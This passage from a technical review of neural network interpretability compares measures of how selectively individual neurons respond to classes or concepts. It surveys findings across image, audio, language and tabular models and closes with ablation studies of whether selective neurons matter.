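Even when the ranges are cleanly separated, as in neuron C, a single neuron in the next layer can't pick out dogs, for the same reason that a probe with one weight and one bias can't. The next layer would need several neurons with different thresholds. If c is C's activation, the combination

ReLU(c − 1) − 2 ReLU(c − 2) + ReLU(c − 3)

is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, cars and ships. A network could learn these weights, but finding separate ranges in a neuron does not show that it has.

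### Neurons that respond to absent concepts

A low activation can also mean that something in the input is pushing the neuron down. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. The simplest such neuron has a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept and a positive input from somewhere else. For example, let f measure how much fur an image shows and s how much of a spaniel's snout:

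a = ReLU(f − 2s)

A furry animal with f = 3 and no spaniel snout gives an activation of 3. If a spaniel snout with s = 2 is also visible, the total is −1 and the activation is 0. An image with neither fur nor snout also gives 0. After the ReLU, the activation therefore does not distinguish an image with no relevant evidence from one in which the snout has cancelled the evidence from the fur. A search for the highest activations would return furry animals, which would give a researcher no reason to think of spaniel snouts. Hesse and colleagues therefore also search for the inputs with the lowest totals before the nonlinearity.

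La Rosa and colleagues found evidence that negative activations can have specific meanings when they examined a layer without a ReLU in another network, DenseNet161. In the middle range, close to zero, 95% of neurons had vague labels, compared with only 5% in the most negative and most positive ranges. An example from a language model is the OLMo-7B neuron that promotes the word "when" at strongly negative activations.

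Hesse and colleagues tested for encoded absences in three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In VGG19, a convolutional network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with patches that activate the neuron least. In ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was much weaker in a vision transformer, where the averages were −0.14, −0.18 and −0.24.

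A NOT in a compositional formula means only that a concept and the neuron's activations occur in different places. That is also true of concepts that have no effect on the neuron, so a NOT does not show that a concept suppresses it. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in concepts that Mu and Andreas's method had marked with NOT, activations fell barely more than with random patches.

In ResNet-50, several neurons that matter for a particular class responded to features of that class and were suppressed by features of a similar one, as with the Border Collie and the Leonberger, two dog breeds. This would help a network choose between similar classes, but the analysis is qualitative.

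A training experiment gives stronger evidence that networks use the absence of a feature as information. Hesse and colleagues trained a network to distinguish benign from malignant skin lesions, using images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch next to it and no malignant lesion did. The network relied on the patch, and its accuracy dropped to 2% when the researchers put the patches on the malignant images instead. A standard correction penalises the network during training if the patch contributes to the score for "benign". With this correction, the network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch, which suggests that it was treating a missing patch as evidence of malignancy.

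Hesse and colleagues then extended the penalty to the patch's effect on the score for "malignant", and the figure rose to 43%. On images without patches, the network reached 81% accuracy, the same as one trained without the bias. But when the patches were on the malignant images, its overall accuracy was still only 59%, so the extended penalty weakened the shortcut without removing it.

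## How is a neuron's preference for a class measured?

In the toy layer, neuron A is the obvious class detector. But neuron C has its highest value for ships, and a threshold between 3 and 4 would separate every ship from every other image. Whether C prefers ships depends on the measure, and researchers use several that can give very different results for the same neuron.

### Comparing class averages

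Morcos and colleagues adapted the selectivity index from neuroscience. They compute a neuron's average activation for each class, take the highest of these averages, μ_max, and compare it with the average over all other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 0 if the neuron has the same average for every class, and 1 if it responds to only one class. For A, it is (8 − 0)/(8 + 0) = 1. B averages 4 on cats and 4/3 on the other three classes, which gives 0.5. C averages 4 on ships and 2 on the rest, which gives 0.33.

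Doubling all of a neuron's activations leaves the index unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. If C's values were 11, 12, 13 and 14, its index would be 0.08, although the classes would be just as easy to tell apart. Negative averages can put the index outside its intended range. If a gated neuron averaged 1 on cats and −0.9 on everything else, its index would be 1.9/0.1 = 19.

When there are many classes, a neuron can have a high index without preferring a single class. A neuron that responds equally to 20 of 1,000 classes and not at all to the rest has an index of 0.96, because the 980 classes it doesn't respond to bring μ_rest close to zero.

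Averages also don't show how the responses are spread within a class. A neuron that gives 100 for one cat image in a hundred and 0 for the others has the same cat average as a neuron that gives 1 for every cat image. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) gives two extreme constructed cases with ten classes of 100 images each. In the first, the neuron is on for one image and off for the other 999, and its index is 1, the same as for a perfect grandmother cell. In the second, the neuron responds strongly to every class but slightly more to one, and its index is only 0.06, although its highest activations all come from that class.

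### Looking at the highest activations

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reported that networks trained to recognise scenes develop neurons that detect objects. They took the 60 images that activated a neuron most and asked people what the critical parts of those images showed. If 50 of the 60 showed a lamp, the neuron's precision for lamps was 50/60, or 0.83. They called a neuron an object detector if its precision was above 0.75. With labelled images, a researcher can calculate the same measure without human raters:

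precision = (images of the class among the top k) / k

Suppose the toy layer processes 100 images of each class and k is 60. The 60 images that activate A most are all cats, and the 60 that activate C most are all ships, so both neurons have a precision of 1. B responds similarly to cats and dogs, so about half of its top 60 will be cats.

Precision ignores members of the class that are not in the top k. If there are 1,000 pictures of lamps, a neuron that responds to only 60 of them can still have a precision of 1.

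Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, proposed a graded version. They take up to 100 images whose activation is at least 70% of the neuron's maximum, and weight each image by its activation. They then count how many classes, M, they need to account for a chosen share of the total weight. With N images, the index is

(N − M) / (N − 1)

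The index is 1 if a single class is enough and 0 if every image counts as a separate class. A neuron that needs ten classes to account for 100 images still gets a high score of 0.91, so Rafegas and colleagues list the M classes along with the index.

### Ranking all the inputs

Another approach is to treat the neuron as a detector for one class and see how well it ranks that class above the rest. For any threshold, some share of the class will be above it (the hit rate), and so will some share of the other images. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first share against the second as the threshold moves. The area under this curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a random member of the class has a higher activation than a random image from the other classes, with ties counted as half:

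AUC = P(a_class > a_other) + ½ P(a_class = a_other)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Neuron A has an AUC of 1 for cats, and C has an AUC of 1 for ships. B's AUC for cats is 0.83, because its activation is always higher for a cat than for a car or a ship, but the same for a cat and a dog. C's AUC for cats is 0, which also means perfect separation, but with cats having the lowest activations. The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so negative values and added constants cause no problems.

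However, when a class is rare, the AUC can make a neuron look like a better detector than it is. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes with 100 images each, and 1% of the images from other classes activate the neuron more than every ship image does, while the rest activate it less than any ship image. The AUC for ships is 0.99. But a threshold low enough to catch all 100 ship images also lets through 999 others, so only about 9% of the images above it are ships.

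Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, compared the neuron with the network's answers instead of the labels. They calculated the correlation between a neuron's activation x and the probability p that the network assigns to a class:

correlation = E[(x − x̄)(p − p̄)] / (σ_x σ_p)

Here x̄ and p̄ are averages over the images, and σ_x and σ_p are standard deviations. If the network mistakes some wolves for dogs, a neuron's response to those wolves raises its correlation with "dog", but would lower any label-based measure of its preference for dogs. If the toy network is always right and completely certain, the correlation is 1 for A with cats, 0.58 for B with cats and 0.77 for C with ships.

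The AUC and the correlation both measure whether a neuron's activations are consistently higher or lower for a class than for other classes, so they miss classes in the middle of the neuron's range. For neuron C and the dog class, the AUC is 0.33 and the correlation is −0.26.

### Measures based on information and entropy

Mutual information covers cases like this, but it averages over all classes. A neuron that identifies one rare class perfectly therefore has a low score, because it says little about most images. Amjad and colleagues proposed Kullback-Leibler selectivity (KL selectivity) for such neurons. For each class y, they calculate how far the neuron's activations t for that class differ from its activations in general:

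D(y) = Σ P(t|y) log₂ [P(t|y) / P(t)]

A neuron's KL selectivity is its highest D(y) across all classes. If we record only whether each neuron is on or off, A's KL selectivity is log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits, because A is on for all cats but only a quarter of all images. B is on for half of all images, which gives 1 bit, and C is always on, which gives 0. If we record the full activation value, C also reaches 2 bits.

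Mutual information is the average of D(y), with each class weighted by how common it is. For A, D(y) is 2 bits for cats and about 0.42 bits for each of the other classes, which gives the average of 0.81 bits calculated earlier. KL selectivity is therefore never lower than mutual information, and the gap grows with the number of classes. A neuron that is on for exactly one of 1,000 equally common classes has a KL selectivity of almost 10 bits but a mutual information of only 0.01 bits.

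KL selectivity is also high for a neuron that is active for every class except one. For example, a neuron with values of 0, 8, 8 and 8 for the toy classes has a KL selectivity of 2 bits but a selectivity index of only 0.2. This makes KL selectivity useful for finding neurons that a class suppresses. But because it takes the highest value over all classes, a chance fluctuation in a class with few images can inflate it.

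Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a measure for language models called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. The classes are the languages of the input text, not the tokens the model chooses among. For each language k, they calculate the share p_k of tokens for which the neuron is active. They then divide each share by the sum of all of them, which gives p′_k, and compute the entropy:

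LAPE = −Σ p′_k log p′_k

A low score means that the neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. If we apply the formula to the toy layer in bits, A scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores 2, which is the maximum for four classes. Researchers have since applied LAPE to the features of sparse autoencoders, as in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), and to classes of sounds, as Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) did in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*

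Dividing by the sum removes all information about how often the neuron is active. Suppose one neuron is on for 90% of cat images and 10% of the images in each other class, and another is on for 0.9% of cat images and 0.1% of the images in each other class. Both have a LAPE of 1.21 bits, but their KL selectivities are 1.15 and 0.006 bits. A neuron that is active for only one token in the whole collection gets a perfect score of 0. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore excludes neurons that are hardly ever active, as Tang and colleagues had done. In LLaMA-2 70B, the largest model Tang and colleagues studied, a neuron had to be active for more than 51.5% of the tokens in at least one language.

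Tang and colleagues then kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages can still count as specific to each of them. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons, but their counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so each neuron was counted for about 1.5 languages on average.

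LAPE also depends on what counts as active. In models with gated neurons, Tang and colleagues checked only whether the gate was above zero, so a neuron can count as active even when its activation is strongly negative. The researchers also tried a version that used average activations instead of probabilities. Switching off the neurons that this version selected for one language did more damage to other languages than the probability version did.

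The measures rank the three toy neurons in different orders:

| Measure | A (cats) | B (cats) | C (ships) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Precision in the top 60 | 1 | about 0.5 | 1 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Correlation with class probability | 1 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| KL selectivity, on/off | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| KL selectivity, full value | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
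| LAPE (low means selective) | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

### The same neurons under different measures

Gale and colleagues tested how much such differences matter in trained networks. They mainly used AlexNet, a 2012 network that classifies ImageNet images. They recorded its activations for the 721,536 images it classified correctly and analysed 233 feature maps from the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 neurons from the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 from the second (fc7).

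Class-selective neurons were common by the selectivity index. In fc7, 1,487 neurons, about two thirds of the sample, had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The table shows the neuron with the highest index and the neuron with the highest precision in each layer, this time with precision measured in the top 100 images.

| Neuron | Selectivity index | Precision |
|---|---|---|
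| conv5, highest index | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| conv5, highest precision | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| fc6, highest index | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc6, highest precision | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7, highest index | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc7, highest precision | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Across all the neurons, the correlation between the index and precision was 0.38. The index often failed to single out one class. In fc7, neurons had an average index of 0.848 for their highest-scoring class and 0.831 for the second highest. One neuron scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its highest activations was orangutans. We would expect this, because a neuron can have an index close to 1 if it is inactive for most of the 1,000 classes.

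Gale and colleagues also used stricter measures. A grandmother cell would have higher activations for every member of its class than for any other image, and they found none. They then measured what share of a class's images had higher activations than every image outside the class. The highest share was 8%, for an fc7 neuron that responds to Monarch butterflies and has an index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97. A single mislabelled photograph among more than 700,000 could greatly lower a neuron's score on this test. But the results were similar when they allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to come from other classes.

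The fc6 neuron with the highest precision also responds to Monarchs. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were Monarchs, so it clearly meets the 0.75 criterion for an object detector. But the data contained 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that selected only those 60 images would miss 95% of them. The neuron's activations for Monarchs ranged from 0 to 95, with 72 Monarchs at 0.

A lower threshold includes more Monarchs but also more images of other classes. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues looked for the class and threshold with the highest informedness, which is the hit rate minus the share of other images above the threshold. One neuron reached 0.91 for Monarchs, out of a possible 1, yet they report that more than 99% of the images above its threshold were not Monarchs. Their own counts imply a maximum of about 98%, but either figure means that Monarchs were a small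 minority of those images. This is because Monarchs made up only 0.17% of all the images, so even a small share of the others outnumbered them.

They found the same disagreement in two other convolutional networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Network Dissection had identified 49 feature maps in three versions of these networks as bus detectors. For each map, at least 40 of the 100 images with the highest activations were not of buses. The feature map that best matched the outlines of buses in one version of GoogLeNet averaged 72.5 on buses and 22.8 on other images, but none of its top 100 images were of buses.

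Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly activate each neuron and asked volunteers whether they could see a common object in them. For only 3.1% of fc6 neurons, at least 80% of the volunteers saw one. The object the volunteers named for those neurons matched the class with the highest selectivity index just 19% of the time. People described the images generated for one conv5 feature map as dogs, but its selectivity index was highest for computer monitors.

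They conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, but acknowledge that this depends on how selective a neuron has to be to count as one. They did find that some neurons respond much more to one class than to others. They think these neurons detect features that are more common in that class, such as something about the look of a Monarch, rather than the class itself.

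### Choosing a measure

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures of how well a concept describes a neuron. They took the correct labels for a neuron's concept and either randomly deleted half of them or added the same number of wrong ones. A reliable measure should fall in both cases. Correlation with the labels fell in both for more than 99% of the neurons. Precision among the highest activations never fell when they added wrong labels, because it ignores inputs that don't activate the neuron. The AUC for one class against the rest fell noticeably for only 53% of the neurons when they deleted labels.

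The AUC failed mainly on rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is on for exactly one class, which makes up 0.1% of the images. If we delete half the labels for that class, the AUC falls from 1 to 0.99975, while the correlation falls from 1 to 0.71. On neurons whose concept was known, such as output neurons, correlation also best matched each neuron to the right concept.

The choice of measure matters less for some purposes, such as predicting the effect of removing a neuron. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a neuron's scores for all 365 scene types in their data to predict which type the network would get worse at recognising without that neuron. They were right 38% of the time, whether they used the selectivity index or the correlation with class probability.

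The choice of measure should therefore depend on the question. Precision is enough to show whether a neuron's strongest responses mostly come from one class, but showing whether the neuron could detect the class by itself also requires the hit rate at the same threshold. Correlation works well for comparing many neurons, particularly when classes are rare. Correlating activations with the network's probabilities instead of the labels shows whether a neuron follows the network's answers. KL selectivity with several bins can find neurons like C, or neurons that are off for only one class. LAPE suits neurons that are clearly on or off, as long as the researcher excludes those that are rarely active. The selectivity index is easy to calculate and works best for ReLU networks with few classes, but even there it can't distinguish a neuron that responds to a whole class from one that responds to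 a single image.

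## Where are class-specialised neurons found, and how common are they?

In image classifiers, neurons that respond to whole classes are mostly in the later layers. This is clearest in small networks with few classes. In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and measured the percentage of each class's images that switched each neuron on. In an MNIST network with ten hidden layers, most neurons in the first two layers were on for some images from several classes. In the deeper layers, each neuron was on for either almost all or none of a given class's images.

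A deep neuron that fits this description can respond to several classes. For example, it could be on for every 3, 5 and 8 and off for every other digit. There are 1,024 ways to divide ten digits into "on" and "off", and the neuron is on for exactly one digit in only ten of them.

Davel and colleagues also measured how many different on/off patterns a layer produces for the images of one class. If n of the class's N images give a particular pattern, the perplexity of the class is

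e^H, where H = −Σ (n/N) ln(n/N)

and the sum runs over all patterns. The perplexity is 1 if every image gives the same pattern, and N if every image gives a different one. With about 1,000 test images per class, it was close to 1,000 in the first two layers and close to 1 in the later layers, provided the network was deep and wide enough. Most of the drop happened within a few layers.

Two classes can share an on/off pattern even when the perplexity is 1. In the toy layer, every image of a class gives the same pattern, but cars and ships share one, with A and B off and C on. Davel and colleagues give better evidence that the patterns distinguish the classes. They estimated from the training images how often each neuron is on for each class, then classified new images by combining these estimates across a layer, using only whether each neuron was on or off. In the later layers, this was about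 as accurate as the network itself, so the on/off patterns there identify the class, even if no single neuron does.

The change is more gradual in networks with many classes. Rafegas and colleagues found no class-selective neurons in the first layer of VGG-M, a convolutional network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In the third of its five convolutional layers, about 5% of neurons were fairly selective. In the fifth, more than half had a selectivity index above 0.6, which means that the 100 images that activated them most came from about 40 classes or fewer, compared with about 95 classes for 100 images picked at random. But only about 20% of neurons in the fifth layer had fewer than 20 classes among their top 100 images, and even those may respond to a group of classes. Colour selectivity became less common with depth, falling from about 40% of neurons in the first layer to about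 20% in the deeper layers.

Neurons that respond mainly to one class seem to be rare even in late layers, as Gale and colleagues found when they compared measures of selectivity in AlexNet.

### Neurons for wheels and neurons for cars

Many neurons in later layers respond to something other than an output class. For example, a network that classifies vehicles may have a neuron that responds to wheels, which would be active for cars, buses and bicycles. It could help the network recognise all three classes without being specific to any of them.

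*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard early method for finding such neurons. It used a collection of images with 1,197 labelled concepts and counted a neuron as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap score (IoU) was above 0.04. La Rosa and colleagues later extended the method to lower activations.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this IoU threshold of 0.04 as surprisingly low, and notes that only a small fraction of neurons pass it even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors. If the neuron's area and the concept's area are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means about 8% of each overlaps the other. But the method uses only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations, so a concept covering 5% of all positions could not score above 0.1 even if the neuron responded to nothing else. Bau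 and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

They also asked people to judge the labels, using an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In its fifth and last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 neurons had a human-written description that the raters agreed with. The raters also accepted the label from Network Dissection for 71% of those 194 neurons, or about 54% of the whole layer. The corresponding figure for the first layer is about 22%, partly because the collection had few labels for simple patterns.

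Colours and textures were the most common concepts in the first two layers, and most detectors for objects and parts were in the fifth layer. Networks trained on scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects in it. But a lamp detector in a scene network is specialised for a concept rather than an output class, because the output classes are places such as living rooms.

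### The same order in vision transformers

An early neuron in a convolutional network receives input from only a small patch of the image, so it cannot respond to a whole object. Vision transformers do not have this restriction, because attention can combine information from the entire image in the first layer. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, tested whether neurons in vision transformers still progress from simple to complex features across layers. They labelled neurons in four of these models with a method based on CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. For each neuron, the method picks from 20,000 common English words the one that best fits the images with the highest activations.

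The order was similar to that in the convolutional network ResNet50. Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones. Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, and this number roughly doubled in later layers. In the first layer of one transformer, 19 neurons had the label "green", while most labels in late layers applied to only one or two neurons.

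Three of the four transformers were trained without a fixed list of classes, for example by filling in missing parts of images. Neurons in late layers can therefore prefer kinds of objects without training on class labels. But the study can't show whether such neurons are more common in late layers than neurons with clear labels are in early ones, because Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the labels that scored above the average for their layer. That left 300 to 350 of the 768 neurons in almost every layer.

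They also trained three of the transformers further, on either 200 bird species or eight types of blood cell. The late layers then had fewer distinct labels, and the labels shifted towards concepts relevant to the new task. For blood cells, labels for colours and textures became more common and labels for objects, animals and plants became rarer. For birds, the share of labels for animals and plants rose only slightly on average.

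Individual neurons may matter to a class long before the last layer. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traces a path of influential neurons through the network for each image and counts how often each neuron appears for a given class. In every layer, certain neurons contributed more to specific classes. An early neuron could do this without being specialised for a class. For example, a neuron that responds to orange patches could contribute more to "tiger" than to "ship".

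### How many labels would fit by chance?

A neuron with no real preference can still receive a label if researchers test it against enough concepts. Suppose each of the 1,197 concepts in Network Dissection had a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold for such a neuron, independently of the others. About 70% of these neurons would then be labelled as detectors of at least one concept.

An experiment by Bau and colleagues suggests that most of their neuron labels are not due to chance. They replaced the 256 neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them, known as a rotation of the layer. The rotated layer contains the same information, and the next layer could undo the mixing, so a network could classify images just as well. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If most labels had been due to chance, this number should have stayed about the same, because there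 were still as many units and concepts to match. The remaining 20% are not necessarily chance matches, since a mixture of neurons can still carry some information about a concept.

Good performance doesn't require neurons that match concepts, either. Bau and colleagues found significantly fewer concept detectors when they trained the same network with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. The network's accuracy was 50.5% with batch normalisation and 50.0% without.

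### Testing the labels on new images

Another way to deal with chance matches is to choose a label using one set of images and test it on another. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) does this for all 64 neurons in a late, fully connected layer of a network that recognises ten types of scene. The images came from SUN2012, a collection of scenes with objects labelled by people. For each neuron, the researchers compared the images that gave at least 80% of its maximum activation with those that gave at most 20%. An algorithm then searched a hierarchy of concepts from Wikipedia for the description that best separated the two groups.

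They then retrieved up to 100 images from Google for each label. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of the images in a first batch activated the neuron, and did so for 32 of the 64 neurons. An earlier study used the same procedure with a different network and another scene collection, ADE20K, and confirmed labels for 19 neurons. Because the networks also differed, the increase doesn't show that one collection produces more specialised neurons than the other.

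Sen Sarma and colleagues kept a fifth of the retrieved images for a second test, which compared each neuron's activations for its own label with those for the other labels. Activations for the neuron's own label were significantly higher in 29 of the 32 neurons. At the 5% level, we would expect one or two of 32 tests to be significant by chance. If we divide the significance threshold by 32 to allow for this, the difference remains significant for 26 neurons.

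These neurons respond more to their own labels, but most also respond to many images for other labels. The reported medians imply that any activation above zero counts as activating the neuron. On average, about 53% of the images for other labels activated it. The table shows how six of the confirmed neurons responded to the images from the second test.

| Neuron's label | Images of the label that activate it | Other images that activate it |
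|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 95% | 23% |
| Dishwasher | 80% | 26% |
| Snowy mountain (neuron 19) | 100% | 46% |
| Skyscraper (neuron 43) | 100% | 67% |
| Cars (neuron 28) | 95% | 73% |
| Fence | 100% | 79% |

Even in a late layer of this ten-class network, only eight of the 32 confirmed neurons have an output class as their label: six have "snowy mountain" and two have "skyscraper". Most of the other labels name objects typical of certain scenes, such as a toilet or a dishwasher.

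A neuron's label can also hold for one kind of image but not another. In the ADE20K study, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), the images that matched one example neuron's label but did not activate it were mostly computer-generated, whereas the neuron's original images were photographs.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, tested labels on images from a text-to-image model instead. They studied neurons in the second-to-last layer of several classifiers. To exclude neurons that respond about equally to most images, they kept only those whose 99th-percentile activation was more than ten times their median. They took the 20 images that activated each remaining neuron most, cropped them to the most active area, and sorted the crops into groups. CLIP supplied two candidate labels for each group. They then generated images from each label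 and measured the activation rate, the share of those images whose activation was in the top 1% of the neuron's normal range.

In one example, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards" both seemed to fit the top images for a neuron in ResNet-18. The test favoured the first label, with an activation rate of 98%, compared with 26% for the second.

In ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Ji and colleagues calculated the 86% after discarding every label with a below-average rate, which raises the average. Without this verification step, it was 73%. An ordinary image from the original data would reach the top 1% only 1% of the time, so the remaining labels are clearly related to what activates the neurons. But the researchers do not report what share of neurons or labels passed, so the result does not show that well-defined neurons are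 common.

The test also depends on how realistic the generated images are. For a network trained on satellite photographs, which the image generator imitated poorly, the average fell to 75%.

Ji and colleagues also describe a neuron in ResNet-50 that responds to cats' eyes. When they ablated it, accuracy fell mainly for cat-like animals. This is evidence that the network uses the neuron to classify those animals, although the neuron's label is a body part they share.

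### Sounds and medical records

Class-specialised neurons can also appear for classes that a network never learned to predict. Kawamura and colleagues studied an audio network trained without labels to predict hidden parts of recordings. They tested it on eight collections of speech, music and everyday sounds. They excluded the least active 5% of its 36,864 neurons and kept the 1% whose activity was most concentrated in a few classes, or 2% for the two collections of everyday sounds. They then assigned neurons to the classes for which they were most often active.

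Almost every class had at least one specialised neuron, and the average was about 102 per class. These counts are weak evidence of how common such neurons are, because a 1% cut-off selects about 350 neurons in any network of this size, even an untrained one. Comparing networks is more informative. In a network of the same design trained on labelled sounds, the same cut-offs selected about 55 neurons per class, and only 87% of classes had at least one. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that training on fixed classes may limit the range of sounds for which neurons specialise.

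They checked whether similar classes in different collections shared neurons, but did not test each neuron's label on separate recordings. The classes for female speakers in two speech collections shared many neurons, as did those for male speakers. Classes for notes in the same octave also shared neurons across two collections of synthesiser sounds. The neurons for everyday sounds overlapped less. The neurons for coughs in one collection overlapped more with the neurons for dogs in the other than with its neurons for coughs. This suggests that some neurons respond to acoustic properties that a class happens to have, rather than to the class itself.

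To test whether such neurons affect classification, Kawamura and colleagues set groups of them to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random neurons. Zeroing the 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz raised accuracy for country and pop, which we would not expect from neurons that support classical and jazz. They interpret the rise as the removal of a source of errors. Zeroing 26 random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech lowered accuracy for both emotions and changed it little for the rest, while random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. In both experiments, the selected neurons influenced the answers more than random ones did, but only the emotion result matches the classes that the neurons were selected for.

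Knauer and Rodner searched TabPFN for grandmother cells by testing whether single neurons matched any of 24 broad groups of diagnoses. The diagnoses were concepts, not output classes, because the network predicted outcomes for emergency patients, such as admission to intensive care. The layers they examined have 2,304 neurons, which makes 55,296 possible pairs of a neuron and a diagnosis group. More than 2,700 of these pairs would pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level by chance alone, so they corrected statistically for chance matches.

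Knauer and Rodner therefore multiplied their p-values by twice the number of pairs and reported the best pair for each of four prediction tasks. Two were significant, one pairing a neuron with congenital malformations (selectivity 0.73 out of 1) and the other pairing a neuron with transport accidents (0.62). The other two had selectivities of 0.53 and 0.30 and could easily be due to chance. Even the significant results depend on assumptions, in particular that scores for different neurons and diagnoses are independent, which they acknowledge may not hold. They did not test the pairs on a separate group of patients.

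The four pairs were in layers 1, 8, 9 and 12 of 12, and Knauer and Rodner suggest that TabPFN may have no preferred depth for such concepts. However, only two of the pairs were significant, those in layers 8 and 12, and two neurons are too few to show whether TabPFN differs from image classifiers in this respect.

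## Do some neurons matter more than others?

A network may not depend on a neuron even if that neuron responds to only one class. To find out whether class-selective neurons matter more than others, Morcos and colleagues ablated neurons one at a time in three image classifiers: a fully connected network for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They compared each neuron's selectivity index with how much the network's error on test images increased without that neuron.

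Selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage ablating a neuron did. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if ranking the neurons by selectivity and by damage gives the same order, and −1 if it gives opposite orders. On MNIST it was 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had almost no effect when ablated. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the less selective neurons tended to matter more. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective neurons did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. The results were similar with mutual information in place of selectivity. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), a summary for general readers, concluded that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing neurons with no obvious preference.

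### Small losses overall, large losses for a few classes

Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy hides what a specialised neuron does. They ablated neurons in a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 types of place, and measured accuracy separately for each class. One neuron in the fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms.

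Each class had the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. Youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points, roughly half of the overall drop.

Other neurons followed the same pattern. Removing one that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. No single removal in the layer lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point, but more than half lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a more selective neuron tended to cause a larger drop in the class it affected most. Removing selective neurons still lowered overall accuracy less than removing unselective ones, which agrees with the earlier result.

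The averaging argument works best for networks with many classes. In a network with ten classes, such as one trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, losing 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is much easier to notice. Averaging therefore can't fully explain why selective neurons looked unimportant on those datasets.

### Could the class drops be noise?

The largest accuracy drop among 365 classes tends to exaggerate a neuron's real effect, because some classes lose accuracy by chance. Suppose that removing a neuron changes whether the network is right about 8 of the 200 test images in each class, and that gains and losses are equally likely. The average drop is then zero, with a standard deviation of √8/200, or 1.4 points. But with 365 classes, there is a 76% chance that at least one class has 8 losses and no gains, a drop of 4 points. The expected largest drop is about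 3.8 points.

The drops of 15, 23 and 50 points are far too large for this kind of noise to explain. Noise could explain typical maximum drops of 10 points only if removing one neuron changed the result for almost a quarter of the images in every class. The affected classes also make sense, since a network without its bed neuron should have trouble recognising bedrooms and youth hostels.

To help rule out noise, Zhou and colleagues also ran a control in which they rotated the layer, as Bau and colleagues had done, and ablated the resulting random mixtures of neurons. Picking the largest class drop exaggerates the effect of ablating a mixture just as it does for a single neuron, but single neurons still produced larger drops in both AlexNet and ResNet18.

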